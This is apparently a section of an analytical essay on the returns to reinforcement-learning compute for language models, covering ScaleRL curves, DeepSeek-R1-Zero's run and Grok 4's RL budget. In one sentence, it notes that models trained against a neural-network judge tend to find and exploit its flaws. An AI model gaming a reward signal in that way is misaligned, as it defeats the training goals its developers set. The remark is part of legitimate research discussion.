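| Run | Ceiling A | Exponent B | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL (8B model, 14,000 tokens per answer, batch size 768) | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch size 512 | 60.5% | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| Batch size 2,048 (the 100,000 GPU-hour run) | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| 32,000 tokens per answer | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
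| Llama-4 Scout | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| Mathematics and code together: mathematics score | 59.5% | 2.05 | 2,896 |
| Mathematics and code together: code score | 61.5% | 1.09 | 1,675 |

Raising the limit on answers from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 added 3.5 points to the ceiling but more than quadrupled the GPU-hours needed to reach the curve's midpoint. If both runs started at a pass rate of 30%, the fitted curves would give the standard run 54% after 5,000 GPU-hours and the long-answer run 36%. The long-answer run takes the lead only at about 35,000 GPU-hours, so a laboratory that compared pass rates after a short trial would choose the run with the lower ceiling. Fitting a curve to the trial might not prevent this mistake, because by 5,000 GPU-hours the long-answer run has made less than a fifth of its total gain, which is little evidence of where it will level off.

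Some of the 3.5-point rise in the ceiling may come from inference compute, which the user pays for, because a model with more room to reason can write longer answers in use as well as in training. This would fit Ord's claim about length. How much of the rise comes from inference compute is unknown without answer lengths for the two runs.

Runs with larger batches also improve more slowly at first and do better later. Each update draws on more answers, so it is more reliable but takes more compute. Raising the batch size from 512 to 768 made no clear difference to the ceiling, and raising it to 2,048 added 3.5 points. The run with a batch of 2,048 also did much better on outside benchmarks. Entropy, a measure of how varied a model's choices of token are, fell at nearly the same rate per step with batches of 768 and 2,048. Researchers often track entropy for signs that a model has stopped exploring,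 but in these two runs it did not indicate which would do better.

Varying the number of answers per problem between 8 and 32 made little difference in the ScaleRL experiments. *IsoCompute Playbook*, a study of how to divide sampling compute in RL, finds that the best number rises with the compute budget and then levels off, though it examined RL in which the model trains only on its own fresh answers. The findings may be compatible, since 8 to 32 answers could be near the plateau for the budgets and batch sizes ScaleRL used. The ScaleRL team expected that differences might appear with batches above 2,000.

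Model size had the largest effect. Scout, the larger model, has a ceiling ten points above the standard run's, and it passed the smaller model's performance with one-sixth of the RL compute. It was also more stable. Fewer than 2% of its answers hit the length limit, perhaps because a larger model is better at following the instruction to stop. The compute comparison excludes pretraining, which took more compute for Scout. The result suggests that RL compute yields larger gains on a stronger model, but it doesn't show whether the extra pretraining was a good use of a developer's total budget.

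A model can have different RL slopes in different domains, even within a single run. In the run that mixed mathematics and code, the exponent was 2.05 on mathematics and 1.09 on code. The tenfold increase in compute centered on each curve's midpoint accounts for 83% of the total gain on mathematics and 56% on code.

### Does a better recipe cancel Ord's factor of two?

In February 2026, Epoch AI used the recipe comparison to question Ord's estimate. It reads ScaleRL's slope as more than twice GRPO's, even when the chart is read as Ord reads the o1 charts, with the score on an ordinary axis and compute on a logarithmic one. The slope of o1's curve would then reflect the recipe OpenAI had in 2024 and might be a poor guide to later ones. Epoch AI suggests that recipe may have been wasteful because RL was such a small part of the cost of training that OpenAI had little need to economise. It expects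 considerable progress since then, largely from better and more varied training tasks, and advises taking the 10,000x figure "with a grain of salt".

Ord claims that RL has half the slope of inference, so doubling RL's slope would make them equal. The rise from 20% to 80% on AIME would then take 100x more RL compute instead of 10,000x. By Ord's conversion rate, a GPT-level jump would take 1,000x more instead of 1,000,000x. For a developer whose RL compute already matched its pretraining compute, that jump would still raise total training compute about 500-fold.

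Whether the doubling applies to frontier models is much less certain. It depends first on the recipe OpenAI used for o1. The team's GRPO run was unstable, so any recipe that worked would look good beside it. The leave-one-out variants all worked, and among them the reported gap between CISPO and DAPO's loss was about an eighth of the exponent. If o1's recipe was closer to those variants than to plain GRPO, better algorithms would have improved on it much less. A higher ceiling can also account for part of a steeper slope. For a model that starts at 30%, raising the ceiling from 52% to 61% makes the middle of the curve 41% steeper in percentage points with no change in the exponent.

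Another problem, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that the ScaleRL experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so the two sets of curves are not directly comparable. Epoch AI also notes in a footnote that returns to inference may be better than Ord estimated, because his figures mostly leave out methods such as generating many answers and choosing the best. If so, the slope of RL would have to more than double to match that of inference. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, for tasks a model can already solve with more inference compute, using more compute for inference often looks more efficient than using it for RL.

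Ord's replies in the forum discussion of his essay address the causes of the poor slope more than the quality of recipes, but some bear on the objection. He said his main claim was that the push compute gives to AI progress is weakening, unless a new form of scaling appears or a breakthrough rescues the present one. A recipe that doubled the slope at the frontier would presumably be a step toward such a breakthrough. In another reply, he estimated that RL would contribute a fifth of future gains, apart from its role in making longer answers useful, if developers scale inference by two orders of magnitude for every one of RL and each order of RL brings half as much improvement as an order of inference. With a doubled slope and the same split, RL's share would be a third (calculated from his figures).

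The same discussion covered lengthening answers as a cause of the poor slope. The commenter Jacob wrote that if answer length grows as the k-th power of the number of training steps, the scaling exponent is worse by a factor of k + 1. The ScaleRL runs test this only loosely. Raising the length limit delayed the curve more than fourfold but left the exponent almost unchanged, at 1.89 against 1.92. That looks more like a fixed increase in compute per step than a slope that worsens as training goes on, but without answer lengths at each step, the result cannot rule out Jacob's account.

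Jacob also argued that RL compute started so small that developers found it cheaper to add compute than to write new problems. He expected them to spend more on problems too as compute becomes expensive, which would move the returns some way towards those of pretraining. Epoch AI similarly credits better tasks with much of the progress since o3. The ScaleRL experiments provide little evidence about the effect of new or better problems, because nearly all of them reuse one fixed set of mathematics problems.

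A steeper curve also approaches its ceiling sooner. At ten times the midpoint compute, a run with an exponent of 1 has made 91% of its total gain and a run with an exponent of 2 has made 99%, so another tenfold increase would add almost nothing to the steeper run. To keep improving the model, the developer has to raise the ceiling. Larger batches do that but slow early progress. The other two methods that worked in these experiments were using a larger model, which takes more compute to pretrain, and allowing longer answers, which take more compute every time somebody uses the model.

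## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a training curve from a small RL budget

Most of the ScaleRL experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, and OpenAI left the numbers off its compute axes. DeepSeek, which developed GRPO, has published a training curve for a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, along with the machine time the run took. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which the team later revised, first described the model, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) followed in *Nature*. The run is a useful test of the pessimistic reading because its budget is known. It also shows that the slope of a training curve can depend heavily on where the horizontal axis begins.

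### RL on a model that had only been pretrained

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. It skipped the initial stage in which most developers, including the ScaleRL team, train a model to imitate worked solutions. It told the model only to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags, without specifying what the reasoning should contain.

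DeepSeek used fixed rules to assign two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. It did not use another neural network as the judge, because models tend to find and exploit such a judge's flaws over a long training run.

DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all use the tags correctly, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A right answer therefore counts for more on a hard question, where few answers are right, than on an easy one. The loss also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the current model every 400 steps.

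In the ScaleRL comparison, GRPO had a low fitted ceiling and became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, while DeepSeek ran it for more than 100,000. The two versions of GRPO probably differed a lot. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero's successor, R1, it set the clipping margin so wide that a token in a good answer stayed in the update until it had become 11 times as likely. DeepSeek warned that a narrow margin cuts out many tokens and harms performance. The ScaleRL result for GRPO may therefore be a poor guide to DeepSeek's recipe.

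Each training step generated 512 answers to 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek counts this as 1.6 passes through the training questions, so the R1-Zero run repeated questions far less than the largest ScaleRL run did.

### The AIME curve and its two end points

R1-Zero's pass rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% before RL to 77.9% at the end, according to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The first version, from January 2025, gives the same starting score but a final score of 71.0%. The calculations below use 77.9% because it also appears in the *Nature* supplement and comes from the fuller account of the run.

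The reason for the difference is not obvious, but my guess is that DeepSeek reran two tests under different settings. Of the six results the first version lists for R1-Zero, only two changed in later versions: the AIME pass rate and the score on GPQA Diamond, which went from 73.3% to 75.8%. These are also the two benchmarks on which DeepSeek averages over 64 answers per question. The other four results are identical: 95.9% on the MATH-500 problem set, 50.0% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, a rating of 1,444 on Codeforces, and 86.7% on AIME by majority vote. If the first version's results had come from an earlier copy of the model, more training would probably have changed those four too.

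R1-Zero gained 2.95 log-odds units over the run using the later figure and 2.58 using the earlier one, so the choice changes the gain by only about an eighth.

### Longer answers, and a jump when the limit rose

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands throughout training. DeepSeek did not reward length directly, so longer answers presumably became more common because they were more often right. The model also came to use words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often as at the start. Part of that increase may reflect longer answers, since DeepSeek reported how many times the words occurred, not their rate per token.

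At about step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The score and the average answer length then jumped, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the new limit. This is some of the most direct published evidence for Ord's length claim, because the recipe otherwise stayed the same. The change also means the curve covers two training set-ups.

The gain may not have required very long answers at inference. According to the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens in its benchmark tests. If it applied that cap to R1-Zero's final AIME score, the model improved without exceeding the old training limit. The higher training limit may have helped by letting the model finish long solutions that the software would otherwise have cut off and marked wrong.

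DeepSeek also saved compute by raising the limit on answer length only for the last fifth of its training steps. In the ScaleRL experiments, a run that allowed long answers from the beginning needed more than four times the compute to reach its midpoint.

### Where the logarithmic axis starts

DeepSeek plots AIME scores against training steps on a linear axis. To compare the curve with OpenAI's, we have to replot it on a logarithmic axis, which can't show the model's starting score of 15.6% at step 0 because it has no zero. We therefore have to choose the step at which to start counting.

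The next table shows how much depends on that choice. It assumes that the score was still 15.6% at the chosen step.

| Counting starts at | Orders of magnitude to step 10,400 | Points per tenfold | Log-odds per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 0.73 |
| Step 16 | 2.8 | 22 | 1.05 |
| Step 100 | 2.0 | 31 | 1.46 |
| Step 1,000 | 1.0 | 61 | 2.90 |

Step 1 has little meaning as a starting point in this run, because DeepSeek generated answers in rounds of 8,192 and made 16 updates from each round. Through step 16, the model learned only from answers it had generated before any training, so the whole tenfold increase from step 1 to step 10 falls within the first round. Counting in rounds instead of steps shortens the axis by 1.2 orders of magnitude and makes the slope over 40% steeper, although the training is the same.

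The later starting points have a different problem. The model had surely improved by step 1,000 and may have by step 100, and any progress before the starting point has to be subtracted from the gain. If the score had reached 30% by step 100, for example, the rest of the run would have added about 24 points, or 1.04 in log-odds, per tenfold increase in steps.

The shape of the curve between its ends therefore matters a great deal. The paper's text gives scores only for the two ends, but two simple curves through those points show the range of possibilities.

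| Step | Score if each step adds the same amount | Score if each tenfold from step 1 adds the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.7% | 31.1% |
| 100 | 16.2% | 46.6% |
| 1,000 | 21.6% | 62.1% |
| 10,400 | 77.9% | 77.9% |

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* calls the improvement "steady and consistent", which on an ordinary axis suggests something closer to the middle column. On a logarithmic axis, a curve of that shape is almost flat for three orders of magnitude and then rises steeply, because the tenfold increase from step 10 to step 100 covers less than 1% of the run and the last tenfold increase covers 90%. The jump at step 8,200 means the real curve cannot follow either shape exactly. The steps after the jump span only a tenth of an order of magnitude, so a gain of 5 points there would look like a slope of nearly 50 points per tenfold increase in steps.

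Steps are also an imperfect stand-in for compute. The run averaged about 10 GPU-hours per step, but the early steps must have used fewer than the late ones because their answers were shorter. If GPU-hours per step grew linearly to ten times their initial value, the stretch from step 100 to the end would cover 2.7 orders of magnitude of compute instead of 2.0, and the slope in the third row of the first table would fall from 1.46 to 1.08. This is a milder version of the effect Jacob described in the discussion of Ord's essay.

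### The comparison with o1

Two slopes in the first table happen to be close to the two that Ord read from OpenAI's charts. R1-Zero gained 0.73 in log-odds per tenfold when counted from step 1, close to the 0.69 of o1's RL curve. It gained 1.46 when counted from step 100, close to the 1.39 of o1's inference curve. Someone could therefore use the same run to support or reject Ord's slope claim, depending on the starting step.

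The first point on OpenAI's chart is already at about 33%, and OpenAI has not said how much RL the model had received by then. We also don't know what o1 would have scored without RL.

A fairer comparison would take two scores that both models passed, such as 33% and 66%, and measure the factor by which RL compute grew between them. This avoids having to choose a starting point, because the total compute used to reach each score is a definite quantity. For o1 the factor is about 100x. For R1-Zero, measured in steps, it would be about 3x if each step raised the score by the same amount, and about 130x if each tenfold increase in steps did. The first result would be strong evidence against the slope claim, and the second would fit it well. DeepSeek would need to release the scores and machine time at intermediate steps to settle which is closer. Even then, the two models would differ in pretraining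 and training recipe.

The ScaleRL formula includes the score at zero compute as a parameter, which avoids part of the difficulty. Its curve is steepest around the midpoint of the gain, so a nearly flat start has little effect on the result. Applying the formula to R1-Zero would still require intermediate scores, and the change in the length limit would make a single fitted curve hard to interpret.

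### What 3.75% of pretraining means

The run used 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost about $202,000, excluding preparatory experiments on a smaller model with different GPUs. With this training, R1-Zero roughly matched the AIME score of the version of o1 that OpenAI announced in September 2024.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts the run at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. That implies about 2.67 million GPU-hours of pretraining. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for the full training of DeepSeek-V3, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research tools. That total should be slightly higher because it includes some work after pretraining. The 3.75% is therefore a ratio of GPU-hours on the same type of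 processor.

The ratio would be much lower in arithmetic operations, because processors generating text one token at a time spend much of their time moving data. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, which is probably an overestimate, the run produced about 53 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion in pretraining. Each RL token takes about 10 operations per active parameter, for writing it, checking it against the reference copy and learning from it, while a pretraining token takes about 6. RL therefore used roughly 0.6% as many operations as pretraining. This estimate leaves out the extra work of attending to long texts, but that work is not enough to close the gap. We need to know which unit each developer used before comparing their RL shares.

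Machine time is the better unit for Ord's cost claim, because developers pay for processors by the hour. RL took 3.75% as much machine time as pretraining, so it could have grown about 27x, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, before the two were equal. Growing tenfold would have raised total machine time by about a third, and growing 27x would have nearly doubled it. In January 2025 DeepSeek was therefore still in the range where Ord says scaling RL is cheap.

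AIME would have been too easy to show much of the benefit of that growth. If R1-Zero had kept gaining 0.73 in log-odds per tenfold increase in training, another 1.4 orders of magnitude would have raised its score to about 91%. At twice that slope, it would have reached about 97%. These scores are only about 6 points apart, so a developer would need harder problems to tell a discouraging slope from an excellent one.

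### DeepSeek's later budgets

DeepSeek has since moved closer to spending as much on post-training as on pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a technical report from December 2025, puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, so less than a tenfold increase would make the two equal. That share is at least 2.7 times R1-Zero's, although the comparison is loose because post-training includes work other than RL. If we count all of DeepSeek's spending on R1-Zero and R1, the earlier share was about 5.5%, and the increase over the year could be as small as twofold.

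The report argues that models with public weights had fallen behind on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on post-training. DeepSeek can see its own training curves, so its decision to spend more suggests that returns had not collapsed at R1-Zero's level of spending. This evidence is mild because the company also increased the variety of training tasks, to more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. It kept GRPO but made several changes to keep long runs stable. One ensures that training on a token updates the same parts of the model that were active when the model generated it.

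DeepSeek also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, on reasoning tasks alone, with a weaker penalty for long answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this variant surpassed GPT-5 and matched Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning, while the standard model performed about as well as GPT-5. As with R1-Zero's jump, some of the best results came when the model was allowed to write longer answers.

A single curve like R1-Zero's is harder to draw for these newer models, because their RL compute is spread over several runs and the final score also depends on how the specialists' skills are merged. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialists with RL in six domains, including mathematics, programming and search. It used them to generate training data for one general model, then gave that model thousands of further RL steps. In its model card for V4-Pro (2026), DeepSeek describes training domain experts with imitation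 and GRPO, then merging their skills by distillation, in which a single model learns to reproduce the experts' behaviour.

Pretraining has grown too. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 2.9 times as many operations as V3's. If DeepSeek kept the RL share constant, RL compute would also have to rise by a factor of about 2.9, and the absolute gap between RL and pretraining compute would widen as the models grow.

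### The same run on other problems

The same RL budget produced quite different curves on DeepSeek's tests other than AIME. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, R1-Zero quickly reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest levels and then stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4, and from about 55% to 90% on level 5, the hardest. Accuracy on the hardest problems was still improving after it had levelled off on the easy ones, so measuring only the easy ones would miss the later returns. Even in log-odds, the gains differed, at about 1.7 on level 4, 2.0 on level 5 and 2.95 on AIME, which made the slope on AIME nearly 50% steeper than on the hardest MATH problems.

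RL brought little improvement in software engineering, where DeepSeek had hardly applied it. R1-Zero solved 43.2% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. DeepSeek explains that solutions to software tasks take a long time to check, which made RL too slow to use on them at scale.

On AIME, the chat model scored 39.2%, so more conventional training closed over a third of the gap between the base model's 15.6% and R1-Zero's 77.9%. R1-Zero finished 62 points above the base model but only 39 above the chat model. Some of its early progress may have been learning to answer questions properly, which a developer can teach in other ways.

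R1's development also shows that the gain from RL depends on the starting point. DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning, which brought it to 59.0% on AIME. A first round of RL then raised it to 74.0%, a gain of 0.68 in log-odds, whereas much the same method had added 2.95 to the base model. The final R1 reached 79.8% with about 41,000 GPU-hours of training, less than half of R1-Zero's total, although it benefited from what DeepSeek had learned in the earlier run.

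Memorised answers probably explain little of R1-Zero's gain. DeepSeek took its mathematics questions for RL from competitions held before 2023 and removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, though it acknowledges that paraphrased questions may remain. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, which took place after the base model's training-data cutoff.

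About 100,000 GPU-hours of RL can be enough to raise a strong pretrained model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. This result isn't enough to estimate a rate of return, because DeepSeek ran the recipe only once at this scale and changed the length limit during the run. A second run with a tenth of the budget, tuned for that budget, would give a slope that didn't depend on the first hundred steps.

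## Grok 4: RL compute said to match pretraining

DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero took less than 4% as much machine time as pretraining. Six months after DeepSeek described that run, Elon Musk's company xAI claimed to have used as much compute for RL as for pretraining in Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025. Ord cites Grok 4 as a sign that the period when scaling up RL added little to total training compute was ending. The model could have been an excellent test of how much a very large amount of RL compute improves performance, but xAI published few numbers. They are enough to set rough limits on the return, and the compute needed to scale RL further can be calculated without them.

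### What xAI claimed

xAI's launch post, *Grok 4* (2025), makes four claims about training. The company ran RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. New infrastructure and algorithms made training 6x more compute-efficient. Staff expanded the set of problems with checkable answers from mostly mathematics and code to many more fields. The run produced "smooth performance gains" while using over ten times more compute "than had been used previously".

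The post doesn't specify whose previous compute that was. Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*, reproduces a launch slide and reads it as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3's reasoning mode, and The Information also reports ten times Grok 3. But Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, reports that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times the RL compute of any rival model. A machine-made transcript of the event, Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), gives Ba's remark in nearly the same words. Both versions could be true if Grok 3 had already matched the largest RL run elsewhere. The comparison with Grok 3 is more reliable, because xAI could only guess how much compute its competitors had used.

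A third version concerns training as a whole. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that training Grok 4 took more than ten times the processing power used for its predecessor. Musk said on stage that training had grown tenfold with each generation, so Grok 4 had 100 times as much as Grok 2.

That is hard to reconcile with RL compute only equaling pretraining compute. If pretraining stayed the same and RL rose from a tenth of it to all of it, total training compute would grow from 1.1 units to 2, or 1.8x. Independent estimates also suggest a small increase. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25 operations and Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, and separately puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. Training compute therefore grew about 17x over the two generations, with nearly all the growth coming before Grok 4. Tony Wu, an xAI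 research scientist, said that the extra compute went into pretraining between Grok 2 and Grok 3, and into reasoning and RL between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Musk probably got his number by multiplying a tenfold increase in pretraining by a tenfold increase in reasoning and RL.

The slide is a weak source. Lambert notes that its vertical axis has no labels and warns readers not to treat it as precise. xAI did publish a training curve that plots accuracy on a difficult exam against compute, but it did not give compute figures, the number of answers the model wrote, or the GPU-hours used.

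### What "pretraining scale" could mean

The phrase could mean only that the RL run used as many GPUs as a pretraining run, regardless of how long it ran. The slide supports a stronger reading, that the two stages used equal amounts of compute. It is still unclear whether compute is measured in machine time or arithmetic operations, which gave very different RL shares for R1-Zero.

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a GPU can process thousands of tokens in parallel and do a lot of arithmetic each time it fetches a block of the model's weights from memory. When a model writes an answer, each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the GPU has to fetch the weights again, along with the stored record of the text so far, and it does little arithmetic per fetch. Generating many answers at once lets them share each fetch of the weights, but each answer needs its own stored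 record, and long chains of thought fill the available memory.

Estimates of the resulting gap vary widely. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL 5% to 20%, though their appendix uses 1% to 10% for RL. Another possible estimate comes from Grok 4's prices. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists $3 per million tokens that the model reads and $15 per million that it writes. Reading resembles pretraining and writing resembles RL, so if prices are proportional to machine time, RL would perform about a fifth as many operations as pretraining in the same time.

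The next table applies these ratios to a run with equal machine time on both stages. It takes the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale and assumes that Grok 4's pretraining took the 4.6 × 10^26 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3.

| Basis for the estimate | RL operations as a share of pretraining | Total for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Wu, main text | 44% | 6.6 × 10^26 |
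| Price of writing against reading | 20% | 5.5 × 10^26 |
| Denain and Wu, appendix | 14% | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| Equal operations instead of equal time | 100% | 9.2 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI's total of about 5 × 10^26 operations fits the lower estimates and is far from the last row. An informal forum estimate also supports equal machine time, with about 3 × 10^26 operations for pretraining and 0.6 to 0.9 × 10^26 for RL, or a fifth to a third as many. Equal operations would have required roughly two to seven times as much machine time for RL as for pretraining, and nobody at xAI claimed that RL took that much longer. Equal machine time is therefore the most plausible meaning, though all these estimates rely on the same few public statements.

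Epoch AI also estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors and cost $490 million. It warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is large. Performing the estimated 5 × 10^26 operations in 246 million hours would require about 57% of the H100's peak speed at the usual 16-bit precision, well above Denain and Wu's ranges even for pretraining. Either xAI used faster, lower-precision arithmetic or at least one of the two estimates is off.

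If half of those hours went to RL, the RL run took 123 million GPU-hours, about 1,200 times as many as either R1-Zero's run or the largest ScaleRL run. It would have lasted 26 days on 200,000 GPUs.

### What the tenfold increase bought

xAI's own training curve used Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 disciplines wrote its 2,500 questions. At the launch, a speaker said that the model's score without tools started in single digits and climbed gradually to about a quarter as training compute grew. The exam is useful here because the score had plenty of room to rise.

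The slope of this curve depends on how much RL compute the model had used at its starting point. If the model reached the single-digit score, somewhere between 5% and 9%, with a tenth of the final RL compute, the last tenfold increase added 16 to 20 points. That is 1.2 to 1.8 in log-odds, roughly double the 0.69 of o1's RL curve or more. But if the curve began near the start of RL and covers three orders of magnitude, the slope is only 0.4 to 0.6 per tenfold increase. R1-Zero's curve has the same problem, although DeepSeek did publish the number of steps.

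The alternative is to compare Grok 4 with Grok 3's reasoning mode on the same tests. On the 2025 AIME, Data Phoenix reports 77.3% for Grok 3 with one attempt per problem. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports 93.3% when the most common of 64 answers to each problem is scored. At the Grok 4 launch, xAI claimed a perfect score for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on a problem in parallel and compares their results. The 2025 exam had 30 problems across two papers, so the improvement from 93.3% to 100% amounts to two problems.

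The exam is also too easy for its scores to distinguish a good slope from a poor one, as with R1-Zero. Ten times more RL compute would raise Grok 3's score from 77.3% to about 87% at o1's rate and to 93% at twice that rate, a difference of less than two problems out of thirty.

Grok 4's gain on GPQA is less impressive. xAI reported 84.6% for Grok 3's reasoning mode, apparently also with voting, while the best score reported for Grok 4 at launch was about 89%. That is a gain of 0.39 in log-odds, little more than half of o1's gain on AIME from a tenfold increase in RL compute. Higher scores were possible, since Epoch AI now lists a best score of 97%.

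If Grok 4 had ten times the RL compute of any rival, as Ba claimed, its lead over the best rival gives some indication of the return on that compute. xAI paid for an independent assessment, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. Grok 4 scored 88% on a composite of three mathematics contests, including the 2025 AIME. The previous best was 85%, shared by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. The composite covers only 105 problems, so Grok 4's lead amounts to about three problems.

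| Comparison | Scores | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| HLE without tools, over an unknown stretch of RL | 5–9% to about 25% | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| HLE, adding tools | about 25% to about 40% | 0.7 |
| HLE, adding parallel agents | about 40% to 50.7% | 0.4 |
| GPQA, Grok 3 reasoning to the best Grok 4 result | 84.6% to about 89% | 0.4 |
| Three contests, best rival to Grok 4 | 85% to 88% | 0.3 |

The gains are calculated from the scores. The second and third rows do not directly reflect the size of the RL budget, but they show how much other factors can contribute to a headline score. Only about half of Grok 4 Heavy's 50.7% on HLE came from the model working alone and without tools.

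The parallel agents also allow a rough estimate of the return to inference compute. Musk said that Heavy uses about ten times as much inference compute, and it gained 0.4 in log-odds on HLE. On AIME, o1 gained 1.39 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in inference compute. The methods differ, since o1 probably gained by reasoning for longer and Heavy by comparing separate attempts. Still, Ord's two-to-one ratio between inference and RL may not hold on a broad exam where the model often lacks the relevant knowledge.

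### What else changed between Grok 3 and Grok 4

The score differences above reflect changes in the training recipe as well as in compute. The most important recipe change is probably the new training problems. Grok 3's RL had centred on mathematics and code, whereas HLE covers subjects from organic chemistry to Hebrew syllables. Training on a wider range of subjects could raise an HLE score considerably without more compute. The HLE slope may therefore measure the value of new data more than that of a longer run.

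Grok 4 also practised using tools during RL, while Grok 3 had to work out how to use them for itself, according to xAI staff at the launch. Comparing only results without tools removes most of this effect, but xAI's published mathematics scores mix results with and without tools. Epoch AI argues that the AIME and the HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students, should not have included a Python setting, because people take these exams by hand. One AIME problem that no model had solved without tools becomes easy with a short script.

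xAI has not published how many tokens either model used per problem, so these scores cannot test the length claim.

The sixfold efficiency gain also complicates the horizontal axis. If xAI used ten times the machine time and each hour did six times as much useful training, effective compute rose 60x, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. The return per tenfold increase in effective compute is then 56% of the figures above. The GPQA gain falls from 0.39 to 0.22, and the most favourable reading of HLE from 1.2–1.8 to 0.7–1.0, the lower end of which is close to o1's slope.

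xAI may have meant something else. If the "order of magnitude more compute" already includes the better efficiency, machine time rose by only about 1.7x. Grok 3's RL would then have taken about 60% as much time as Grok 4's. Since the slide apparently uses one scale for RL and pretraining, a real tenfold increase in machine time seems the more natural reading. Efficiency gains also came from two sources, infrastructure and algorithms, and they affect the axis differently. Better infrastructure produces more answers per hour, while a better algorithm makes the model learn more from each answer, and xAI gave only the combined figure.

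Grok 4 was also less impressive outside the targeted tests. It scored 12% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, or 21% with a prompt from its training, according to MathArena, whose evaluators grade proofs without knowing which model wrote them. Epoch AI thinks language models have struggled with hard proofs because developers can't easily check them automatically, which makes RL difficult to apply. Lambert considered Grok 4 a major technical achievement but found it unpleasant to use and "a bit benchmaxxed and overcooked", meaning tuned too closely to benchmarks.

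Lambert also denies that the slide shows RL saturating. In July 2025 he saw no sign that developers were near the top of the curve. The scores are consistent with his view, but they fit diminishing returns about equally well.

### The price of the next tenfold increase

The cost claim does not depend on these scores. If RL compute is a fraction r of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r). The next table converts this into dollars using Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4, split into $245 million for each stage.

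| RL as a share of pretraining | Extra cost | Total training cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | $22 million | 1.09 |
| 10% to 100% | $220 million | 1.8 |
| 100% to 1,000% | $2.2 billion | 5.5 |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | $22 billion | 9.2 |

If the RL curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, each row of the table adds the same improvement but takes ten times the RL compute of the row before, whether RL compute is below or above pretraining compute. According to the slide, Grok 4 took the second step, which nearly doubled total training compute. The next step would be the first too large for a company to treat as an addition to an existing budget.

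Greater efficiency is one way to reduce this cost. If xAI could find another sixfold improvement, a tenfold increase in effective RL compute would need only 1.7 times the machine time, and total training cost would rise by a third instead of growing 5.5-fold. Ord's arithmetic holds for a fixed recipe, and Grok 4 shows how much the recipe can change within five months. It is unclear how often a developer can repeat such a gain, since part of it probably came from fixing inefficiencies that had not mattered when RL used little compute.

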